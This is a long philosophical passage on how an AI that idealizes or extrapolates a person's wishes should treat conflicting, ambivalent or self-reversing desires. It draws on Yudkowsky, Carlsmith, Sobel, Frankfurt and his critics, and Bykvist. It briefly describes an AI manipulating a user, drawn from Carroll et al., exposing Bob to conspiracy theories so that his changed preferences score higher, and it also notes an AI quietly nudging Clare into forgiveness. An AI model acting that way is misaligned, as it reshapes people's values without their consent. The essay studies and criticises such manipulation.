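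Information can also create a conflict, as the heat example from the 2026 exchange on LessWrong shows. Before learning that high temperature and spiciness are different things, the person had only a single desire. Suppose that afterwards they value both, and dinner is either a hot, mild soup or a cold salad full of chili. They now face a choice they could not have described before. They might simply rank the two. But if they feel that spice matters more when they have the soup, and that warmth matters more when they have the salad, then learning the distinction has left them muddled.

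It is hard to argue that the conflict was there all along and the fact only uncovered it, because nothing in the old desire favored either successor. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studies how concepts carry over to unfamiliar situations, describes the same pattern in science in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). The everyday notion that it feels hot today has at least two direct successors, the physicist's temperature (the derivative of energy with respect to entropy) and the sensation that neuroscientists study. Sometimes, though, an old concept has only one real successor. Asked whether there were many ways to rework Newtonian concepts for relativity, Armstrong says there were not. So a new fact will divide some desires but not others, and an AI would have to find out which.

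Asking what the person would have valued had they always known the difference may not help, since the answer probably depends on whether they grew up with curry or with soup. Carlsmith raises the same worry about idealization in general. In real life, someone's values can change after they meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is about to start a medical residency, move to Delaware with her, and read Seneca. An idealized person who eventually reads every book and has every experience might also end up with very different values depending on the order, even with the same information, if the early ones affect how they respond to the later ones.

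Armstrong (2014), in *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, suspects that more extrapolation makes agreement among people harder. A fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and an extreme libertarian may treat their neighbors in much the same way, but if each could redesign the universe, the results would have little in common, and most would seem like hell to the others. He therefore suggests finding the coherent volition first and extrapolating it afterwards.

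Something similar could be true within one person. The woman torn between home and the sea may have no trouble deciding how to spend a Tuesday, and may become divided only when she asks what her whole life should be. Yudkowsky replied to Armstrong that the extrapolation would mostly concern concrete situations, in which the person expects what the AI expects, so grand ideals would matter only where they applied to a life someone could actually live. That would probably remove some conflicts between abstract ideals, but it would not help her much, because both of her possible lives are concrete. Reversing the order has limits too, because in the case of heat there is no conflict to reconcile until the person has learned the fact.

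### Comparing lives one has not lived

*Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel 1994) denies an assumption made so far, that the idealized person can understand the options she is choosing between, and concludes that defining well-being by fully informed preferences is unworkable. According to Muehlhauser and crazy88, the argument rests on the claims that a person can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them, and that experiencing one life can leave her unable to experience another without bias.

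In the serial model, the woman lives both lives in turn and remembers everything. If she goes to sea first, she comes home as a retired sailor, whose life at home is different from that of a woman who never left. If she stays home first, her life at sea is affected in the same way. Sobel thinks the most plausible way around this is an amnesia model, in which she lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and gets all her memories back at the end. But whoever then remembers both lives has an outlook of her own, and a sudden memory of contentment at home may be quite unlike the contentment itself when she also remembers forty years at sea. Sobel adds that the process might drive her insane. Murphy (1999) quotes his more general conclusion, that the limitations which idealization removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

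Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, reaches a similar conclusion about what she calls the "birds-eye point of view", from which someone could survey all her possible lives. Norlin (1995), in a review of the article, explains that choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness decides which sensibilities a person will develop, whereas choosing licorice ice cream over peach does not give her new tastes. To appreciate both lives fully, an advisor would have to be so adaptable that she had no personality left with which to prefer one. Norlin objects that Rosati shows the idea to be puzzling, not impossible, and that her arguments do not apply to theories that require only all the information a person is capable of taking in.

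Other replies also lower the standard. Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong summary of the debate, thinks Sobel's case depends on requiring that the judge never err. An advisor who may sometimes be wrong can work from incomplete experience, as people do when they give each other good advice. Gwern also cites a 2006 thesis in which Anton Tupa argues that one can assess a life without taking up the viewpoint of the person living it. Yudkowsky argued similarly in the comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. A version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin an excellent idea, and he doesn't want an AI to count that as a reason to give him any. He would rather use his present values to judge the possible experiences than let each future self's cravings count in full. This seems right about heroin, but it assumes that present values can settle the question, and a torn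 person's present values are themselves in conflict.

An advisor who can't compare two lives has no verdict, which is different from having conflicting verdicts. The commenter torekp suggested on Gwern's post that if some well-informed versions of him recommended life A and others life B, the two lives might be incomparable. An account of well-being need not rank every pair of lives, any more than a definition of baldness must classify every head. Another of Sobel's objections, which Muehlhauser and crazy88 call "too many voices", comes closer to muddle. An idealized person's outlook would keep changing, so there would be many idealized versions of her from different times, and some would give contradictory advice.

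### Choices hidden in the procedure

A designer could avoid all these problems by requiring the result to be coherent. Yudkowsky's 2012 comments suggest this approach. He writes that any rational agent needs a coherent utility function, meaning a consistent scoring of outcomes, and that neither unlimited knowledge nor running a model of the person forward in time is enough to get one out of a messy human mind. The mess arises partly because people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current situation, and typically feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain. The AI would have to turn these judgments into a single scoring "somehow". Suppose a man would pay $5 for a mug but, once he owned it, would want $10 to part with it. The AI could value the mug at $5, $10 or something in between. Any of these values would give a coherent result, and the AI could not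 use facts about mugs to choose among them.

Francene's circular preferences are a simpler example of the same thing. Reversing any one of the three gives a consistent ranking, but each reversal puts a different city first. New York comes first if she reverses her preference for Los Angeles over New York, San Francisco if she reverses New York over San Francisco, and Los Angeles if she reverses San Francisco over Los Angeles. In Carlsmith's story, Francene settles on the first of these. An AI that had to produce a ranking without such an answer from her would have to pick one. If it picked the ranking with New York first, readers would see a clear preference for New York and no sign of the other two possible rankings.

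Carlsmith's most important point for this question is that people have no record of their real values in their heads against which to check an idealization. If a person had one, we could improve her knowledge and check that her values stayed the same. Without one, on the theories he discusses, whatever the idealization produces counts as her values, so a value judgment made in designing the procedure looks like a discovery about her. He asks why coherence should be able to eliminate a person's other values when it could be one value among many. He thinks there is more to say in its favor, and the money pump is surely part of that. Still, avoiding a few wasted ticket fees is a weak reason to eliminate half of what someone cares about.

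Muehlhauser and crazy88 suggest a more open method, based on Nick Bostrom's idea of a moral parliament. The AI simulates many versions of the person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, and some of them vote and trade on what to do. This at least takes account of the differences between versions, but combining their views can produce a conflict that no single version has. Suppose three versions of the woman rank home, the sea and a city career as follows.

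| Version | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | home | sea | city |
| Two | sea | city | home |
| Three | city | home | sea |

Home beats the sea, the sea beats the city, and the city beats home, each by two votes to one. Every member's ranking is consistent, so the cycle comes from the counting. Awarding three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third doesn't help, since each life gets six. Trading might help if the versions care to different degrees, but then the AI must compare how strongly different versions want things. Rosati cites Allan Gibbard's view that such comparisons are as hard within one person as between people. The designers must also decide who sits in the parliament. Muehlhauser and crazy88 point out that if most of a person's possible lives would drive her mad, choosing members at random could let mad versions decide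 the vote.

Carlsmith objects that letting the person choose the procedure herself may not help, because she may be torn about that choice too. Telling her to choose would then be like telling a group that cannot agree on a voting system to vote on it using the best one. Asking her idealized self is no better, because a procedure can too easily produce a self who approves of it. Someone brainwashed into devotion to paperclips might well say that the brainwashing helped her see the truth.

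### What a surviving conflict would be evidence of

Suppose an AI extrapolates the woman's wishes, without forcing them to be coherent, and finds her still torn between home and the sea. The extrapolation may be unfinished, the procedure may be faulty, or she may really be torn. To tell these apart, the AI could repeat the extrapolation with more time, and then with the same information in a different order.

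If the conflict shrinks as she gets more time, the AI probably stopped too early. Someone who learned this morning that spice and temperature are different may know by next week which they care about. A defender of Smith can always say that more reflection would have removed the conflict, and Carlsmith concedes that reflection has no natural stopping point, since one can ask for more whether the limit is ten copies of a person thinking for a thousand years or a hundred copies thinking for a billion. But if the conflict is as strong after a thousand simulated years as it was after ten, there is little reason to believe that it will eventually disappear.

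Changing the order of her experiences helps show whether the procedure caused the conflict. Suppose she is torn if she first reads sailors' memoirs and then spends a year with her nieces, but settles happily at home in every other order. Then the conflict comes from that particular order, and the AI should not report it as a fact about her. Suppose instead that every order leaves her with a clear wish, but in some she wants to stay home and in others she wants to go to sea. Yudkowsky calls this spread, and she would look muddled only if the AI blended the results. Her endpoints may still have a lot in common. Carlsmith doubts that many of his own idealized selves would try to maximize helium or eat as many bricks as possible, and he thinks nearly all of them might deserve some deference.

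If the same conflict appears whatever order the information comes in, does not fade with time, and remains when the AI explains the options differently, it is most likely a fact about the person. Ten pieces of information can come in more than 3.6 million orders, but the AI could test a random sample instead of trying them all. If at least one order in ten would remove the conflict, the chance that thirty randomly chosen orders would all leave it in place is at most about 4%.

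The test can still mislead if all thirty runs share the same mistake about her, so the AI should also check that they get her obvious wishes right, such as the wish to eat this week. The test also fails if the procedure has to return a coherent answer, because then no run will show any conflict. Changing the order can still expose the hidden choice. If all thirty runs give confident answers, but the answer is home in sixteen and the sea in fourteen, something other than the woman's own wishes is determining the answer.

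## Frankfurt on ambivalence, and his critics

An AI might extrapolate a woman's wishes many times, varying the order of the information, and still find her torn between home and the sea. What it should do then depends partly on what it means to be torn. Harry Frankfurt, an American philosopher who taught at Princeton, developed an account of this between 1971 and the early 2000s. He held that a person who is truly torn has no settled wish on the matter. He also thought this was a bad condition to be in, and his critics have mostly attacked that claim.

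### Desires about desires

Frankfurt's 1971 paper, "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", starts from higher-order desires, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. Frankfurt calls the desire that actually moves a person to act that person's "will". Wanting a particular desire to be one's will is a "second-order volition".

Frankfurt's best-known example is the unwilling addict, who craves a drug but also wants to stay off it, and wants to act on the second desire. The craving is stronger, so he takes the drug. Course notes from Pomona College quote Frankfurt as saying that the addict is moved by "a force other than his own". Frankfurt contrasts him with the "wanton", who can have the same conflicting desires but doesn't care which one moves him. Neither man is ambivalent, because the addict has taken a side and the wanton has no interest in taking one.

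It is different if the second-order volitions conflict. An addict who plays the saxophone might want his craving not to determine what he does, but also want it to, because he believes his best playing depends on it. Levine, in *freedom of the will or freedom from the will?*, quotes Frankfurt's warning that a severe conflict at this level "destroys him as a person". This follows from the 1971 paper's definition of a person as a creature with second-order volitions. Someone who can't settle on any has lost what distinguished him from a wanton.

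Asking which second-order volition the saxophonist would like to have may not settle the conflict, because he could be torn about that too. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, describes the resulting regress, in which each conflict has to be settled at the level above. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare add a simpler objection, that it was never clear why a desire should represent the person merely because it is about another desire.

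### Identification and wholeheartedness

In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), Frankfurt looked for a non-arbitrary place to end the series of desires that approve other desires. He compared the problem to checking a sum. Someone who adds up a bill twice and gets the same total could go on checking forever, but at some point she accepts the figure because she expects every further check to agree. Frankfurt thought a person can accept a desire as her own in much the same way, without needing another desire to approve the acceptance. He calls this identification. Someone who identifies with one side of a conflict without reservation is wholehearted.

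The comparison is imperfect. The woman is entitled to stop checking the bill because she is probably right, and boredom wouldn't justify stopping. Someone who still has good reason to doubt which desire to side with doesn't resolve that doubt by deciding to stop thinking about it.

By 1992, in "The Faintest Passion", Frankfurt relied less on decisions and took wholeheartedness to consist in being satisfied with the state of one's will. Feldman and Hazlett, in *In Defense of Ambivalence*, quote his description of this satisfaction as "an absence of restlessness or resistance". An absence doesn't need a further attitude to approve it, so the regress never starts. On this account, Frankfurt says, a person can't end her ambivalence by a mere act of will. She may resolve to forgive her brother and still be as restless as before. Ruth Chang gives the will more power, since she thinks people can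 settle some hard choices by committing themselves. Taylor, in *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, argues that the 1992 version fails too, because it still relies on the person's attitudes towards her own desires, and he wants an objective test instead.

The satisfaction doesn't have to be enthusiastic. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, his 2004 Stanford lectures, Frankfurt (2005) says that people identify by default with most of what goes on in their minds, sometimes with approval and sometimes in weary resignation. A man who has long accepted his sweet tooth identifies with it, even if he isn't proud of it. So an AI shouldn't look for passion as the sign of an undivided will. To use Frankfurt's example, a person can be undivided about flicking a crumb off the table without caring about it at all.

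### Three conflicts over one lunch

An invented case helps distinguish ambivalence from similar conflicts. Clare's father left the family when she was twelve. He has now written to invite her to lunch on Saturday.

Suppose Clare would like to go, but would also like to hear a friend's concert at the same hour. She accepts both desires as her own, and her only problem is that the two events clash. If her father can manage Sunday, the conflict disappears. Otherwise she has to choose, and a helper can reasonably try to find out which matters more to her.

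Now suppose there is no concert. Clare wants to make peace with her father, but she also notices an urge to humiliate him in front of the whole restaurant, and the urge appalls her. In his lectures, Frankfurt gives the more extreme example of a man who suddenly feels a desire to kill the son he loves. Frankfurt says this man has no reason at all to do it, while some philosophers would say he has a weak reason, which much stronger reasons outweigh. In Frankfurt's view, a person has to either identify with a desire or shut it out, and once he has shut it out, it has no place in his priorities, however strong it is. By this standard Clare is as wholehearted as the unwilling addict, even if she gives in to the urge. An AI that added up her desires by strength would misread her, because it would give the urge some weight.

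In the last version, Clare wants both to make peace and to stay away. She sees her anger as a form of loyalty to her mother, who brought her up alone, and she would be ashamed to lose it. She would also be ashamed to become someone who refuses an old man a lunch. She is ambivalent because she wants each desire to move her and can't disown either. As Frankfurt requires, the desires conflict by their nature and not just because of circumstances, so moving the lunch to Sunday would not help.

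For Frankfurt, ambivalence is a division in the will, so a person can have conflicting emotions without being ambivalent in his sense. Clare could feel both warmth and anger towards her father and still be quite sure that she wanted the warmth to guide her.

It can be hard to tell from the outside whether someone has disowned a desire or is still divided by it. Clare might insist that her anger is "not really me" when she has only repressed it. Frankfurt compares the rejection of a desire to an immune response, which may work through repression and without the person noticing. *Wholehearted Love* argues that, on Frankfurt's own assumptions, dissociating oneself from a desire is little more than self-deception. Davenport (2015), who defends Frankfurt's ideal in *The Virtues of Ambivalence*, agrees that Frankfurt is unclear about how wholeheartedness differs from repression. Clare's account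 of herself is good evidence, but an AI that watched her tear up three friendly replies would have some reason to doubt it.

### No hidden wish to find

In the 1987 essay, Frankfurt writes that in ambivalence there is "no univocal answer to the question of what the person really wants". He sometimes says instead that the ambivalent person doesn't *know* what he really wants. Feldman and Hazlett point out that this is misleading, since it suggests there is a fact the person has failed to notice. Frankfurt's considered view is that there is no such fact.

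If Frankfurt is right, then when Clare is ambivalent about the lunch, she has no hidden wish for an extrapolation to find. An AI that accepted or declined the invitation in her name would be forming her will for her and then carrying out its own decision. Frankfurt was not writing about AI, so this is an inference from his view.

The inference is limited because it concerns what Clare wants now, whereas idealization is about what she would want if she knew more, and that question may have a good answer. If she learned that her mother had thrown her father out and hidden his letters, the anger might simply go. Frankfurt leaves room for this. In a footnote to the lectures he declines to discuss whether what matters to people depends on what they *would* care about if they were properly acquainted with it, but he says his account could easily accommodate that view. What someone would care about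 would still be a question of fact. So Clare's present ambivalence doesn't prove that extrapolation would fail to find an answer. The AI would be forming her will for her only if the better-informed Clare was also divided, or if she was united only because the designers had required her to be.

Ambivalence leaves a person without an answer only on the matter that divides her, as with muddle in Yudkowsky's rules. Clare may still be quite certain that she wants nobody to write to her father in her name without showing her the letter first.

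Helpers are likely to overlook the gap because they tend to fill it with their own values. The Experimental Philosophy Blog describes research showing that when a person rejects one of her own desires, people tend to count it as part of her "true self" if the desire is good but not if it is bad. If people judge cases of ambivalence the same way, a friend who believes in family reconciliation will conclude that Clare really wants to see her father, and a friend who admires people who stand up for themselves will conclude that she really doesn't. An AI that learned from such judgments might well do the same.

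Frankfurt's theory is weaker as a protection against an AI that removes the division altogether. In the lectures, Frankfurt argues that a person's will is free if the desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by, even if this harmony came about by chance or through causes outside her control. He is discussing determinism and doesn't consider someone deliberately producing the harmony in another person. But if history is irrelevant, Clare would have a free will even after an AI had quietly nudged her into wholehearted forgiveness, and she would probably be glad. The objection has to rest on her situation before the nudge, when she had not authorized it with an undivided will.

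### Whether a divided will defeats itself

Frankfurt calls ambivalence a "disease of the will". Scanlon sees a shift here in Frankfurt's work, from asking which desires are a person's own to describing an ideal of psychic health. If ambivalence is an illness, it is more tempting to remove Clare's division, because curing something bad for her might be the kindest thing a helper could do.

Frankfurt thinks ambivalence is bad partly because a divided will resembles self-contradiction in belief. Just as someone who both accepts and denies a judgment is sure to be wrong, someone with a divided will is sure to act against part of it, and may keep undoing her own work. Clare, for example, might accept the invitation on Monday, cancel on Wednesday and send an apology on Friday.

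Feldman and Hazlett reply that Clare's state is more like holding separate beliefs that can't all be true, which is often harmless, than like believing a contradiction. They use the preface paradox, in which a careful author believes every claim in her book but writes in the preface that it surely contains a mistake. Both attitudes are sensible, because if the book makes 500 independent claims and each has a 99.5% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 8%. She is better off staying inconsistent, since to become consistent she would have to stop believing things for which she has excellent evidence or stop admitting that she makes mistakes.

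Frankfurt has a fair answer to this. The author's inconsistency rarely causes her trouble because it involves 500 claims, and she seldom has to rely on all of them at once. Clare has only two desires, they directly oppose each other, and on Saturday she must either go or stay away. The paradox proves that inconsistency is sometimes harmless, but Clare's could easily be harmful. Feldman and Hazlett are more convincing when they point out that an ambivalent person need not *intend* to do both things. Clare would be in real trouble if she firmly planned both to go and to stay away, but so far she has conflicting desires and no plan to do either.

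Gunnarsson (2014), in *In Defense of Ambivalence and Alienation*, holds that even acting on both sides need not be self-defeating. He defines ambivalence narrowly. Both courses must be of fundamental importance to the person, she must be unable to conclude that either is better or that they are equally good, and pursuing one must undermine the values that the other promotes. A choice between careers in law and music would not normally qualify, even if the two are incomparable, because a lawyer does nothing to undermine music.

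Gunnarsson's example comes from the film *Donnie Brasco*, in which an FBI agent spends years undercover in the Mafia and grows attached to the life. Gunnarsson extends the story by imagining that Brasco wants to be both an agent and a criminal and can't reach a verdict between them. He then distinguishes five ways Brasco might react.

| Reaction | What Brasco does | Does he reach a verdict? | Is he wholehearted? |
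|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | Chooses one life, and nothing in favor of the other counts for him any more | Yes | Yes |
| Transformation | Finds a third way of life with some of the excitement of crime, mostly on the side of justice | Yes | Yes |
| Residual ambivalence | Chooses one life or a compromise, but feels what he has given up as a loss | Yes | No |
| Division | Lives both lives separately and gives up comparing them | No | Yes, within each life |
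| Radical ambivalence | Lives both lives separately and keeps trying to compare them | No | No |

Gunnarsson reads Frankfurt as often recommending rejection, but allows that Frankfurt may not have meant to rule out transformation. Gunnarsson defends radical ambivalence because he thinks it is sometimes the only way to be true to oneself. Brasco would defeat himself if he worked by night for the same gang he was trying to destroy by day. But he could be a policeman in Berlin during the week and a criminal in New York at weekends, and nothing he did in one city would undo what he did in the other.

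This answers the charge of self-defeat only for people who can keep their two lives apart. Clare can't, because she must either meet her father or not meet him. A man who spends his weekends committing crimes for the Mafia also gives up a lot to be true to himself, and Gunnarsson sets aside whether radical ambivalence is rational or moral, or makes for a good life.

### Whether it stops a person from acting

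In 1971 Frankfurt feared that a severe conflict of second-order desires would either paralyze a person or leave his will to operate without his participation. He held a similar view in his later books, where he wrote that the ambivalent person's will has no "effective guiding authority".

Razinsky, in *Mental Conflict*, accepts that ambivalence sometimes paralyzes people, but argues that they also act on it and that it shapes their other attitudes. One of her examples is Levi, who both loves and hates his mother. He might visit her every week but never stay the night, or defend her to his sisters and complain about her to his wife. Such behavior expresses both attitudes at once. The usual philosophical example of a donkey that can't choose between food and water leaves this out. The donkey's hunger has nothing to do with its thirst, whereas Levi's hatred of his mother may be so bitter precisely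 because he loves her.

Feldman and Hazlett add that a torn person can deliberate well. They imagine John, who grew up in an Inuit community in Canada and loves its traditions, including the annual whale hunt. At college he came to care just as deeply about animal welfare. He returns home shortly before the hunt and is torn about whether to join. He can still weigh the considerations and then go or stay behind without acting erratically.

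Feldman and Hazlett concede that John's action won't express a coherent will, and that he resembles the wanton in this respect. Frankfurt thinks this is the real loss. Suppose Clare dithers until Saturday morning and goes to lunch because it has stopped raining. She may have acted sensibly, but she acted because of the weather, without resolving her own ambivalence. Feldman and Hazlett ask why that is so bad for her. This is a good reply as a point about Clare's welfare, since lunches chosen this way are often good ones.

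But it doesn't help anyone who wants to act *for* her. Clare can go to lunch while still torn, and that is her choice because she makes it by going. An AI that accepts on her behalf can justify this only by what she wills, and her will doesn't settle whether to go. So the fact that ambivalent people can act is a reason to leave decisions to them, and doesn't show that someone else may decide for them.

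### Whether a torn person can be content

Frankfurt also holds that an ambivalent person can't be satisfied with herself. In the lectures, he borrows Spinoza's idea that the highest good people can hope for is a kind of acquiescence to themselves. Frankfurt takes this to mean that they willingly accept the motives that drive them, which they can do even amid failure and terrible suffering. He suggests that this acceptance matters so much because it heals the division that self-consciousness creates within people.

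In "The Faintest Passion", Frankfurt claimed it is a necessary truth that people wholeheartedly desire to be wholehearted. *A Note on Wholeheartedness* (2010), a philosophy blog post, raises two puzzles about this claim. Augustine, Kierkegaard and Nietzsche all praised wholeheartedness, but people should hardly need the encouragement if everyone necessarily wants to be wholehearted already. It is also unclear why some people seem to respond to it with ambivalence.

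Feldman and Hazlett object that this self-satisfaction is the same thing as wholeheartedness, so it can't explain why wholeheartedness is good. They don't think pleasantness can explain this either, since Frankfurt denies that he means a pleasant feeling. Becoming wholehearted may also hurt. If Clare sided with peace but the anger stayed, she would go to every family lunch with anger she had declared foreign to her. That could easily be worse than admitting she was torn.

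Their other example is Sergio, who has been seeing a man called David for a few months. They dance, hike and cook together, but David groans when Sergio wants to analyze what they have just watched on television. Part of Sergio wants to continue the relationship and part of him wants to end it. In one version, Sergio is a "happy cad", content with his inconstancy and not looking for anything more serious. They report Frankfurt's reply that nobody can wholeheartedly want to be ambivalent, and answer that this does not explain why ambivalence is bad for Sergio.

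Perhaps Frankfurt is also wrong that a person can't accept being divided. She can see her division as part of her own history, as John might when he thinks about his childhood and his years at college, and stop struggling against it. Her life would still be coherent. *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* recommends something similar. It replaces an ideal that treats every inner conflict as a defect with an ideal of humility for people who understand themselves as multiple and precarious.

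A defender of Frankfurt could reply that such a person is no longer restless, so by the 1992 test she has become wholehearted about how she lives with the conflict. This seems right. If Clare has settled into being torn about her father and wants to stay that way, the AI does have a clear wish to follow, which is to leave her division alone, but it still has no answer about Saturday.

### When wholeheartedness is the fault

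The boldest objection is that someone with an undivided will can be failing to respond to how things are. In Aeschylus, Agamemnon must sacrifice his daughter so that his fleet can sail. Frankfurt thought the choice forces him to betray himself, since his loyalties to his daughter and to his fleet both define who he is. But most people would surely think worse of Agamemnon if he killed her wholeheartedly.

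Isolated examples don't refute Frankfurt, who admits that circumstances can make it reasonable to be drawn in several directions. He denies only that ambivalence is ever desirable for its own sake. Feldman and Hazlett therefore look for a regular pattern of cases in which people are better off ambivalent. They draw a comparison with driving on the right, which is safer on most of the world's roads. Recommending it for all roads would be a mistake, because Britain is a large and predictable exception.

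Feldman and Hazlett argue that if Sergio loved David wholeheartedly, he would probably love him blindly, and blind love can lead people to overlook a partner's violence or drug addiction. A defender of Frankfurt can reply that Sergio could love David without reservation and still see his faults. Feldman and Hazlett answer that what matters is what *would* happen to Sergio, not what *could*. That may be fair for an ordinary Sergio, but it is a much weaker answer for an idealized one, who by assumption knows all about David.

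John's conflict survives idealization better because it doesn't depend on ignorance. He cares about two things that really do oppose each other. To him, the wholehearted hunters seem to be missing something about whales, and the wholehearted campaigners something about his community, so by his own standards he would understand less if he sided with either. Feldman and Hazlett add that a wholehearted John would in a sense no longer be John, because caring about both is distinctive of him. They would presumably say the same of an extrapolated John who had lost one of the two values.

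Frankfurt's best defense is that wholeheartedness requires less than his critics suppose. He says that neither desire has to disappear or even weaken, and the person only has to be clear about which side she is on. John could side with the whales and still love the hunt. Davenport similarly contends that a criticism John Lippitt drew from David Velleman misses the most compelling version of Frankfurt's view, which Davenport finds mainly in Frankfurt's earlier work.

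Some of the disagreement is about what to call people like this John. Gunnarsson thinks most recent defenders of ambivalence, including Velleman, Cheshire Calhoun and Patricia Marino, defend only what he calls residual ambivalence, in which a person reaches a verdict but feels a loss. By his strict definition, such a person is no longer ambivalent. The difference matters to an AI helper because it lacks an answer only when the person has reached no verdict. If Clare has decided to see her father and grieves a little for her anger, the AI can book the table, perhaps somewhere quiet, and shouldn't tell her that she ought to be happier about it.

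### What a helper can do with a divided wish

If Clare hasn't reached a verdict about the invitation, then on Frankfurt's view the AI has no decision of hers to carry out. It can't accept or decline as her agent, although if it does nothing, the lunch won't happen, which is what one side of her wanted. If she is clear that she wants more time, the AI can help her tell her father so.

Most of the critics' arguments are compatible with this. Feldman and Hazlett deny that ambivalence is bad for people, but they accept Frankfurt's description of it, including the claim that there is no fact about what the person really wants. Their disagreement with him changes the helper's attitude. If being torn can be a proper response to a situation, then Clare's division is what she wants, in all its complexity, and a helper can try to respect it rather than work around it as a fault.

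This may mean looking for an option that honors both sides. Clare could write to her father without meeting him yet, or have lunch with him and tell him that she is still angry. At lunch, she would be there because she wants peace, and she would speak of her anger out of loyalty to her mother. Sergio's casual relationship with David is a similar option, and it would be odd for a helper to insist that he choose between marriage and a break-up.

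Not every conflict can be resolved by compromise. Feldman and Hazlett consider whether John might be content with a quota on whales, or with hunting a robotic whale. They answer that this would satisfy a different man, because John wants this hunt to go ahead and also wants these whales to live. A quota would partly satisfy each wish, but he might feel that it betrayed both rather than just one.

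So the person herself has to accept the compromise. Gunnarsson's Brasco transforms his two projects into a third, and the solution is his because he endorses the new project wholeheartedly. If an AI devised a compromise for Clare and carried it out without asking, it would again be forming her will for her, although it would at least have considered both sides of her conflict. It does better to draft the letter and leave it for her to send, rewrite or set aside.

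## Wishes that reverse once they are granted

Clare is torn before anyone answers her father's letter, but the banana-eater may be calm until the AI acts, because her conflict is between two possible future versions of herself, one with a banana and one without.

| What happens | How the woman with a banana judges it | How the woman without one judges it |
|---|---|---|
| She gets a banana | Bad | Good |
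| She goes without | Good | Bad |

Only the top left and bottom right verdicts come from someone living with the outcome she is judging, and both are bad. Suppose the AI withholds a banana because she would reject it once she had it. It is relying on the opinion she would hold with a banana, but its decision leaves her without one, and then she disagrees. Holding back is one of the two bad outcomes, so it doesn't avoid the conflict.

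Yudkowsky gives some support to treating the two outcomes differently. He writes that people may not want their extrapolated volition to do things "in our name" that their future selves will predictably regret, and not giving her a banana is hardly acting in her name. This distinction makes sense if the AI is a stranger to her. But if it does her shopping every week, leaving bananas off the list is as much its decision as adding them.

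A more formal rule has the same bias. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) propose that an AI should take an action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing, according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. The AI would then never give the woman a banana, since once she had it she would rather the AI had done nothing. Her complaint when she has no banana makes no difference, because the rule compares every action with inaction. If the rule instead compared actions with giving her a banana every week, it would forbid the AI to stop. Carroll and colleagues concede that inaction may be the only policy that passes their test when a person's possible preferences disagree enough.

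### Why a wish might reverse

Such choices are usually called "self-frustrating", a term from Hare and Hedden's *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions* (2015). Krister Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) describes a more serious case than the banana, in which someone knows that he will prefer being single if he marries and prefer being married if he stays single. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007), Bykvist explains that marriage would give him perfectionist ideas that his own marriage could not live up to, while his standards would stay lower if he remained single. Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) describes Cheragh, who has had a novel in mind for five years. Writing it would raise her literary standards until the book no longer met them. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish that she had.

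People often expect more of something once they have done it, so neither person is being fickle. A reversal is therefore weak evidence that the AI misread someone.

Bykvist thinks full information can change a bachelor's mind about marrying if he wants marriage only on condition that he will go on wanting it. On learning that marriage would put him off marriage, he may see no point in it. Most people's wish for a banana is surely conditional in the same way, and a woman who learned that her wish reverses once it is granted might stop complaining. The AI could then leave bananas alone. Yudkowsky must be imagining someone who would complain even after learning this.

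But people don't usually hold an ideal only on the condition that they will keep holding it. Bykvist's example is a person who wants to be honest and healthy in the future, including a future in which he has become dishonest and lazy and no longer cares. Likewise, a bachelor who thinks marriage is sacred doesn't think it would lose its value if he stopped believing in it. Learning more about his later opinions need not change his ideal.

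### When she would be glad either way

Bykvist also describes a philosopher who must choose between a teaching post at Oxford and life as a professional folk fiddler in Sweden. Whichever life he chooses, he will then prefer it to the other. Hare and Hedden call this "self-reinforcing". In a table like the banana-eater's, he would rate either life as good if he had chosen it.

The philosopher isn't muddled in Yudkowsky's sense, because he would not complain whatever happened and each of his possible sets of preferences is consistent. But an AI that had to choose for him would learn very little from this, because he would pass the regret test from the diamond case with either career.

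The 2004 rules don't help here, because there is no muddle to discount. There may be no spread either, since the AI may be able to predict exactly what he will want after each choice. But these predictions give it no reason to produce the academic rather than the fiddler. It could pick whichever suited its designers, and he would still thank it afterwards.

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He now wants never to see them, but he would always want to see them once he believed them. The first exposure counts as −100 by his original preferences, and each later one as +100 by his new ones. An AI that chose the highest total score over a long enough period would convert him. Bob's later gratitude would not be evidence that the AI had treated him well, whereas the banana-eater's complaints at least give an AI some reason to doubt its decision.

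### When the right answer depends on the choice

Under the rule that a person ought to choose whatever he will prefer afterwards, the bachelor ought to have stayed single if he marries, and ought to have married if he stays single. This conflicts with the plausible principle of normative invariance, that whether someone ought to do something should not depend on whether he does it. Bykvist, in *Violations of Normative Invariance* (2007), admits that such dependence seems paradoxical, but argues that it isn't paradoxical in itself. Even if he is right, the rule can't guide the bachelor, because he needs an answer before he has done either.

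Hare and Hedden examine a related problem about belief. They consider what a person "subjectively ought" to do, meaning what she ought to do given her beliefs, even if they are false. A hungry party guest subjectively ought to eat a delicious-looking canapé that, unknown to her, contains botulism. On some theories, what someone subjectively ought to do can depend on what she believes she is about to do. Hare and Hedden call this Decision Dependence.

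An AI that used such a theory could have trouble deciding whether to give the woman a banana. As it became more confident that it would give her one, it would increasingly expect her not to want it, so it would lean towards withholding it. It would then expect her to want one, and lean back towards giving it. The philosopher's two careers would have the opposite effect. Whichever career the AI happened to favor at first would look better as the AI grew more confident of choosing it, so a chance initial preference could determine which career he had.

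Decision theorists call an option "unratifiable" if it looks wrong when you assume you will choose it. Pettigrew warns against applying this idea too quickly to changing preferences, because coming to think you should have chosen otherwise is different from merely liking the other outcome more. The woman could dislike her banana and still agree that the AI had made a sensible decision. If she told the AI only "I don't want this," she could mean either.

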